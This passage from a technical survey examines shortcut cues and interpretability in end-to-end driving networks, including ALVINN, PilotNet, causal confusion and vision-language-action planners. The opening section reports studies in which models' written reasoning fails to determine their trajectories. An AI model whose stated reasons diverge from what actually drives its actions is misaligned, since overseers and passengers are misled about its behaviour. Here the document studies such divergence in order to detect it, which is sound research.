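*VLADriveBench* (2026) found the same contrast between two of these models in the CARLA simulator. ORION's reasoning agreed well with its actions but did not influence them, while Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning agreed less well with its actions but did influence them. *ORION* (2025), the paper that introduced the first model, presented examples in which the trajectory matched the reasoning and called the model's interpretability surprising. Such examples can't support that claim, because reasoning can match a trajectory without influencing it.

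Earlier evidence suggested that many plans actually came from the car's past motion. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several driving models on about 50,000 examples. A model with images and written reasoning scored 92.56 on a planning test. A model with neither, given only text about the car's motion and route, scored 92.92. Replacing the decision in the first model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene lowered its score only to 92.39.

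The researchers then reversed the sideways part of the car's past motion in the input. In every case they inspected, the model's stated reasoning still supported the correct direction while its trajectory went the other way. The researchers had trained these models themselves, so the result shows how easily training can produce reasoning that doesn't determine the trajectory, but it doesn't show that all driving models have such reasoning.

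Across the 349 scenes in the October study, reasoning had a modest effect on Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory on average. Those scenes are much better evidence than the one scene in *CausalDriveBench* that seems to put the model in the same group, where contradictory reasoning left its trajectory unchanged.

### The case for stated reasons

Even an unfaithful explanation can be a useful warning. Yu and colleagues found that 7 of the 26 trajectories that contradicted sound reasoning were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that agreed with it. An investigator can spot such a contradiction without examining the network's internals. A sudden change in the reasoning can also be a warning. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that its trajectory moved 5.3 times as far when the stated reason changed as when it stayed the same. The disturbance could have caused both changes,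 but a changed reason can still signal a larger shift in trajectory because the two tend to occur together.

Kim and colleagues hoped that explanations would help people anticipate what a car will do, which requires the stated cause to be the real one. A passenger who believed the sentence about the parked van would wrongly expect the car to go straight once the van had left. An explanation may also misdescribe the scene. In the sample of Yu and colleagues, 50 of 150 statements were unreliable, and 43 of those cited something the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. They chose scenes for variety, so the rate in ordinary driving may differ.

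Developers can also use written reasoning to train a model. In *Alpamayo-R1*, adding reasoning to training on trajectories cut the trajectory error on difficult scenes from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning "functional" if it improves driving, and point out that functional reasoning need not be faithful. For example, learning to write about construction barriers could teach a model to notice them, even if its planner never uses what the model writes.

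In NVIDIA's own results, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the quality of the reasoning raised the reasoning's grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered its agreement with the trajectory from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85 and kept the grade at 4.5, so contradictions became rarer. But that reward measures only whether the words and the path match, and AutoVLA shows that they can match even when the words have little influence on the path.

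### A test of whether the words matter

Foutter and colleagues require a faithful model to plan a right turn if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right". They also require that the images have no other route by which to restore the original plan. One can test how far a model meets this strict criterion by changing the images and the text independently. The table uses the earlier example of the parked van, now on a straight road, and lists invented shifts to the left for three models.

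| Images | Sentence | Words decide | Images decide | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | "Nudge left because of the van" | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| Van | "Keep straight because the lane is clear" | 0 m | 0.8 m | 0.5 m |
| No van | "Nudge left because of the van" | 0.8 m | 0 m | 0.3 m |
| No van | "Keep straight because the lane is clear" | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |

All three models have the same values in the first and last rows, where the sentence fits the scene, and differ only in the mismatched rows. In the last model, changing the sentence moves the path by 0.3 metres and changing the images moves it by 0.5, so the sentence influences the path less than the images do.

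A convincing version of the test would cover many scenes, include paraphrases as a control, and measure the car's shift relative to the lane. It should also change the stated manoeuvre and the stated reason separately. If "nudge left" moves the car whatever reason follows it, the model is using its stated decision, but the stated reason doesn't explain the steering.

Explanations would be most faithful in a model that steered by them alone, but that model would also act on every mistake in them. In the second row, it drives straight at the van. As long as models misdescribe what is in front of them, it is safer to give the planner the images too, even though the sentence then explains the steering less completely.

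## Detecting and correcting steering that relies on the wrong cues

Interpretation is most useful when it reveals that a network steers by an unreliable cue before the car reaches a place where that cue fails. Pomerleau did this with ALVINN on a highway. He found the cue in the network's weights, worked out why training had favoured it, and changed the training until the network no longer depended on it.

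### Steering by the size of a grass patch

Pomerleau trained the network on less than two miles of a multi-lane highway with grass in the median. Grass contains little blue, so it appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of ALVINN's merged image. The further left the van was, the larger the triangle and the more the van needed to steer right, so the triangle's size was a good guide to the correct steering direction on the training stretch.

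Elsewhere on the highway, a guardrail replaced the grass, and the triangle turned from dark to bright. The rest of the image was much the same, but the network steered in a direction far from the correct one. Pomerleau's test set had 180 images, 32 of which showed the guardrail. The average steering error on those 32 was more than twice the average for the whole set, and he concluded that the van would have driven off the road there.

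The weight diagram showed that all four hidden units had large weights from the upper corners of the image, while the centre and bottom had little effect on the network's output. The upper right corner had large weights because no passing cars had appeared there during training, so it too had always looked the same.

Neither piece of evidence is conclusive alone. Large weights have little effect if their pixels hardly vary, and the guardrail images may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the large weights are in the same corner of the image that the guardrail changed, which makes the explanation convincing. Recolouring the triangle in an ordinary image would test this explanation directly. Pomerleau made such images but used them for training.

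### Why random noise made the steering worse

Adding Gaussian noise, an independent random number for each pixel, to training images is a common way to stop a network from relying on their peculiarities. Pomerleau cites an experiment by Sietsma and Dow in which this reduced a network's errors in classifying waves from 17% to 0.5%. He tried noise with standard deviations from 0.4 to 1.2 on images whose brightness ranged from −1 to 1. Every network trained this way steered worse than the original network, especially on the guardrail images.

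The noise had hidden the lane markings and left the grass visible. When a network averages *n* pixels, noise with standard deviation σ shrinks to σ/√*n*. Suppose σ is 0.8. If a faint marking covers 25 pixels and is 0.2 brighter than the road, its contrast is 1.25 times the averaged noise of 0.16. If the grass covers 100 pixels and is 1.0 darker than the road, its contrast is 12.5 times the averaged noise of 0.08. Training on such images encourages the network to rely even more on the grass, although guardrails and barriers often hide it.

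### Noise shaped like guardrails and cars

What disturbs a driving network is the appearance or disappearance of whole objects. Pomerleau therefore changed coherent regions of the training images, a method he called structured noise. The correct steering direction stayed the same. For each image, on each pass through the training set, the procedure was:

1. Leave the image unchanged one time in four, so that the network also learns from clean images.
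2. Otherwise pick a random starting pixel, with a preference for the upper corners.
3. Find the connected region around it with similar brightness. If the region is about the size of a real object, give it a new random brightness. Matching the surroundings makes the object disappear.
4. If the region is too large or too small to be an object, add a new object there and fill it with a uniform random brightness.

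For the shape of the new object, Pomerleau used the network's own weights. He picked a hidden unit at random and added pixel *i* to the object if

α|*w*ᵢ − *w*ₛ| + (1 − α)‖*i* − *s*‖ < *T*

where *s* is the starting pixel, *w*ᵢ and *w*ₛ are the weights from the two pixels to the hidden unit, ‖*i* − *s*‖ is the distance between them, and *T* is a threshold. The constant α was between 0.1 and 0.3. The first term favours pixels with similar weights, and the second keeps the object compact. An object that covered both positive and negative weights would largely cancel itself out, while one that follows a group of similar weights disturbs the unit as much as an object of its size can. Pomerleau was using his knowledge of what the network responded to in order to generate the distractions it most needed to ignore.

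After this training, the error on the guardrail images did not differ significantly from the error on the whole test set. The weights from the upper corners were now small, and the hidden units mainly detected the line along the left edge of the lane. The dashed line on the right had little weight because it was often hidden or missing.

The original network had driven about four miles on the highway before a bridge with concrete barriers made it swerve and the safety driver took over. Light traffic helped it get that far, because the van swerved slightly towards or away from the few cars it met. The best run of the network trained with structured noise was 21.2 miles and ended where the width of the road changed significantly. These are individual runs, so the ratio of the distances means little, but this network crossed the bridge that had stopped the original one, as expected from the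 change in its weights.

A longer training drive might not have fixed the fault. Suppose steering by the grass gives an error of 1 on ordinary images and 20 where a barrier hides the grass, while steering by the markings always gives 2. If 1% of the images show a barrier, the average error is 1.19 with the grass and 2 with the markings, so training would tend to produce a network that steers by the grass. Barriers would have to appear in more than about 5% of the images to reverse this. Pomerleau considered training only on images where the network disagreed with the driver, but this would also teach the network the driver's mistakes, and it wouldn't help with a bridge that never appears in the recordings.

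His noise mostly altered the edges of the image, so it did little to prepare the network for a car directly ahead that hides the lane markings.

### Causal confusion

The grass was part of the scene that the driver saw, but a network can also learn to steer by something that the driver's own actions produced, such as the brake light on the dashboard or the car's recent path. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* describes this as mistaking a correlate of the driver's action for its cause. The correlation holds in any recording of a human driver, including the test recordings, but it can fail as soon as the network takes over.

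Suppose a car enters a bend whose curvature rises steadily from 0 to 0.01 per metre over two seconds, and the camera takes ten pictures a second. A network that repeats the driver's previous command is off by at most 0.0005 per metre. When the network drives, the previous command is its own. That command starts at 0, so the network keeps repeating 0 and the car goes straight.

The paper describes a controlled study of the problem, in which networks were trained to play video games by imitation. Some were trained on frames with a small symbol showing the player's previous action, and others on the unaltered frames. In Pong, the networks trained with the symbol predicted the player's actions in new recordings more accurately but scored lower when they played.

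The paper cites driving experiments in a simulation based on Grand Theft Auto V that show the same pattern. The networks received an overhead view, with or without the car's past positions.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

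Adding the past positions roughly halved the distance driven. Collision counts varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55), but all three driving measures were worse with the past positions.

The proposed remedy is to test which inputs the network should ignore. The researchers trained one network with random subsets of its inputs set to zero, then let it act with different subsets and recorded the reward. For the games, they first compressed each frame to 30 or 50 numbers. Thirty numbers have more than a billion subsets, so the method estimates how much each number helps instead of trying every combination. In Pong and one other game, the method matched the results of networks that had never seen the symbol.

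The researchers also checked what the method had discarded in Pong by giving the discarded numbers random values and turning the result back into an image. Only the symbol changed, while the ball and paddles stayed the same, which is good evidence that the method had found the false cue. However, the method depends on the compressed numbers representing separate things, and its performance fell when the researchers deliberately mixed the inputs of a simpler task. They had not yet tried it on realistic driving, where they would need a simulator to let the network act on a bad subset of inputs.

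### Cars that stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a related fault, called the inertia problem, in a network tested in the CARLA simulator. The network received a camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next moment, so zero speed predicts not accelerating. After stopping at a red light, the car sometimes failed to start again.

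Among networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, those trained on more data failed a larger share of test drives because the car stood still, and the 10-hour networks drove best in most conditions. The extra hours evidently added examples of the misleading pattern without enough variety to counter it.

The network needs the speed input to decide how hard to accelerate or brake, so removing it would not be a good solution. Instead, the researchers also trained the network to predict the speed from the image. This encourages it to learn visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space or the state of a traffic light. The table gives the percentage of successful drives in an unfamiliar town and weather.

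| Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 90 |
| Moderate | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 13 | 24 |

The gain on empty roads was large, but some cars still got stuck. The smaller gains are less certain. When Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network twelve times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the images, its success rate in dense traffic varied by as much as 42%. Confirming a repair therefore requires comparing several networks trained with it to several trained without it.

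### Repairs and tests since 2025

Later work has not stopped networks from relying on the wrong cues. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) observes that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. Asking an expert for the right action whenever the network gets into trouble is a more general remedy, but an expensive one. The paper also notes that researchers disagree about the cause of the failures, with some blaming covariate shift, in which a network's small errors lead it into situations that the recordings don't contain. A network can suffer from both false cues and covariate shift, and training it on examples of recovery may fix the covariate shift but leave a false cue in place.

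In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) attribute planners' reliance on the car's own motion to the design of the network. Many planners mix the car's speed and motion into their representation of the surroundings early on, which makes it easy to plan from the motion alone. Tang, Feng and colleagues instead use one branch that represents the scene without this information and another that includes it, and combine the two at the end. They report less reliance on the car's motion and better results on open-loop tests. But the final trajectory can still draw on the motion branch, so measuring how much speed matters would require changing that input alone.

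Other remedies change what the network learns from. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to guide training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) argues that human trajectories contain unexplained variation and adds training signals based on the perceived scene. Its planner completed 48.64% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. This score is useful evidence of better driving, but it does not show which cue the network stopped using.

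Some benchmarks barely reveal when a planner cannot see the current traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. The planner still received the car's current speed and a navigation command, but no information about the other vehicles or traffic lights in front of it.

| Input besides the car's own state | NAVSIM score | Successful Bench2Drive routes |
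|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Neither | 72.9 | 2.4% |

A NAVSIM test lasts four seconds and starts with the human driver's speed and acceleration. If the driver was already braking for a red light, the planner can continue braking without seeing the light. Bench2Drive routes are longer and begin with a stationary car, so the planner gets no such hint. The ordinary planner may still respond to traffic, but the experiment shows that a high NAVSIM score doesn't prove it does, so the score is poor evidence that a repair has worked.

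Language-based models may also rely on shortcuts. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it remains unclear whether their better driving comes from understanding causes or from patterns in the text.

### Moving a steering network to the other side of the road

Mehraban and colleagues used heat maps to judge two ways of adapting PilotNet, trained on American roads, to driving on the left in Australia. They tested the methods separately and together. One was to mirror the American images before training, so that the traffic appeared to keep left. The other was fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of local images, in this case 30,000 frames from Queensland highways.

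The table gives the mean squared error of the steering angle and the slope of a line fitted to predicted against actual angles. A perfect network would have a slope of 1. The last three columns show the shares of the heat maps' total influence that fell left of the lane, inside it and right of it, averaged over many images.

| Training | Error | Slope | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
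| American | 343.59 | −0.18 | 25.3% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| Mirrored American | 930.03 | −0.47 | 75.0% | 21.0% | 4.4% |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 0.22 | 41.2% | 48.5% | 10.3% |
| Mirrored American, then Australian | 3.51 | 0.44 | 53.4% | 27.0% | 19.2% |

The researchers conclude that mirroring followed by fine-tuning works best and that the leftward shift in the maps reflects adaptation to left-hand driving. The methods ranked the same on a second, deeper network, with an error of 4.18 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.88 with mirroring first. The error results support a modest benefit from mirroring, although the paper gives only one result per method and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

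The maps do not support the explanation. The network trained only on mirrored images had by far the largest share of influence on the left and by far the largest error. The researchers suggest that it overcompensated, but if 75% on the left is too much and 41% too little, we can't judge from the share alone whether a network has adapted well. Between the two fine-tuned versions of PilotNet, the share on the right also rose, from 10.3% to 19.2%, so the extra influence on the left came from the centre of the lane.

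Both lane lines show where the lane is, so it isn't obvious that a network in Australia should rely on the left. A network that depended on grass along the left edge would rely heavily on the left but have the same fault as ALVINN.

The side of the road is unlikely to fully explain the errors before fine-tuning, because they are so large. If the predicted angle is 0.22 times the actual angle plus a constant and some scatter, the mean squared error must be at least (1 − 0.22)² times the variance of the actual angles. An error of 4.17 therefore implies a variance of at most about 6.9. Always predicting the average angle would give an error equal to that variance. The American network's error was about 50 times as large, which suggests a more basic mismatch, such as in the camera position or the scale of the steering angles. Fine-tuning would correct that as well.

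The negative slope after mirroring may have come from the steering angles used in training. Mirroring turns a right-hand bend into a left-hand one, so the steering angle has to be reversed too. The paper by Mehraban and colleagues describes flipping the images but doesn't mention reversing the angles. If the angles weren't reversed, the network would have learned to steer the wrong way. The paper instead attributes the poor result to reversed road signs and other mirrored details.

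All of these tests used recorded images. One could test whether the fine-tuned networks rely more on the left by moving only the left lane line, then only the right, and comparing the changes in steering. A closed-loop test would show whether the difference matters for keeping the car in its lane.

Yang and colleagues, who removed pedestrians from camera images, were more cautious about applying findings from right-hand traffic to left-hand traffic. They wrote down seven predictions based on 88 images from Boston, then tested them on 148 from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Four held, including the prediction that changing the lighting would move every model's plan further than removing the pedestrian would. But only 60% of the individual measurements stayed within the range found in Boston. A fault found with traffic on one side of the road may well exist with traffic on the other,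 but its size has to be measured again.

### When an unexpected cue is legitimate

A surprising highlight in a heat map is not necessarily a fault. Bojarski and colleagues considered the roadside bushes highlighted in PilotNet's maps a sensible cue because they lined the edge of the road. The grass beside ALVINN's highway also marked the edge of the road, so relevance can't be what distinguishes the two cues.

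Whether a cue is acceptable depends on how the network uses it. Bushes are a reasonable guide on an unmarked road if their position shows where the road ends and the network can manage without them. Replacing them with a fence in the same position should hardly change the steering. If a few bushes are missing, the edge of the asphalt, or a painted line where there is one, should be enough. ALVINN's original network failed the first test because a bright guardrail in place of dark grass disturbed its steering, even though the road had not moved.

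By this standard, the car's speed is a legitimate cue for how sharply to turn the wheel, but not for whether the road bends. The driver's previous command is a riskier cue because its relation to the correct command depends on who is driving.

Removing every roadside cue can make a network drive worse, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2017) found in *Feature Analysis and Selection for Training an End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Controller*. They trained steering networks on 33,700 images from a racing simulator. In three of the four training sets, white shapes covered the sky, the roadside or the road. The networks then drove on new tracks with nothing covered. The table shows how many seconds they stayed on the track.

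| Track | Nothing covered in training | Sky covered | Roadside covered | Road covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-track1 | 65 | 62 | 62 | 10 |
| E-track4 | Finished | 331 | 128 | 13 |
| Motorway | Finished | Finished | Finished | 14 |
| Spring | 444 | 447 | 445 | 13 |
| Torovo | 97 | 96 | 97 | 12 |

The road was indispensable. The roadside made a clear difference only on E-track4, which is bordered by a mixture of grass and sand. The researchers conclude that roadside features help a network generalize. But the network trained without the sky also left that track early, even though the sky gives little information about where to steer. Both networks were seeing parts of the scene that had been hidden throughout their training, and the one trained without roadsides may have failed because it had never learned to ignore them. Keeping the roadside in the training images and varying it, as Pomerleau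 did, gives a network the chance to learn when it is useful.

### A working sequence

Finding and fixing a bad cue takes five steps:

1. **Suspect a cue.** Weight diagrams, heat maps and internal features can suggest one, as can a failure at a particular place. Ask what was constant in the training recordings, and what the driver's own actions produced.
2. **Vary it alone.** Change the cue while the road, the speed and the correct steering stay the same. Then change the road and leave the cue alone.
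3. **Change the data or the model.** Break the correlation in the training images, or change how the input enters the network. Editing an internal feature is quicker, but it may affect other behaviour.
4. **Test again.** Repeat the edits from step 2 on new images, then let the network drive where the old one failed. Train several copies, so that a lucky one doesn't pass for a repair.
5. **Look for a new shortcut.** Ask what the repair itself added to the training data that might predict the correct steering.

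The number of images needed depends on the question. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 images were enough to establish the lighting result in their pedestrian study. Finding out whether a model responded to the danger at all would take from 57 to more than 1,300 images, because few scenes required a reaction.

Suppose a network has learned to steer by a row of bushes, and an engineer retrains it on images in which software has moved the bushes and the road edge independently. The table shows invented changes in curvature, with left turns negative.

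| Change to the image | Correct response | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move bushes and road edge left | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Move only the bushes left | 0 | −0.006 | −0.001 |
| Move only the road edge left | −0.008 | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| Blur the road edge slightly | 0 | 0 | −0.004 |

Ordinary recordings contain only changes like the one in the first row, where both networks are correct. The next two rows show that the repair worked. The last row shows a new fault: the network learned to steer left in response to blur, because the software slightly blurred the road edge whenever it moved the edge to the left.

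The company comma.ai encountered this problem in practice. Like Pomerleau and the PilotNet group, it trained a network on shifted copies of recorded images. The software estimated the distance to each part of the scene, redrew the scene from the new position and filled in whatever had been hidden. Goff and colleagues report that flaws in the redrawn images were correlated with the size of the shift, and that the network used them to predict the steering. Camera images from a real road don't have these flaws, so a network that relies on them loses its cue for steering back.

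Goff and colleagues' alternative is a world model, a second network that generates the video the camera would record as the car moves. When they instructed the model to move the car half a metre sideways, the video showed it moving less than that. A driving network trained on such video could learn to correct too strongly, and testing it on more generated video might not reveal the error. The final test therefore has to include real images and real driving.
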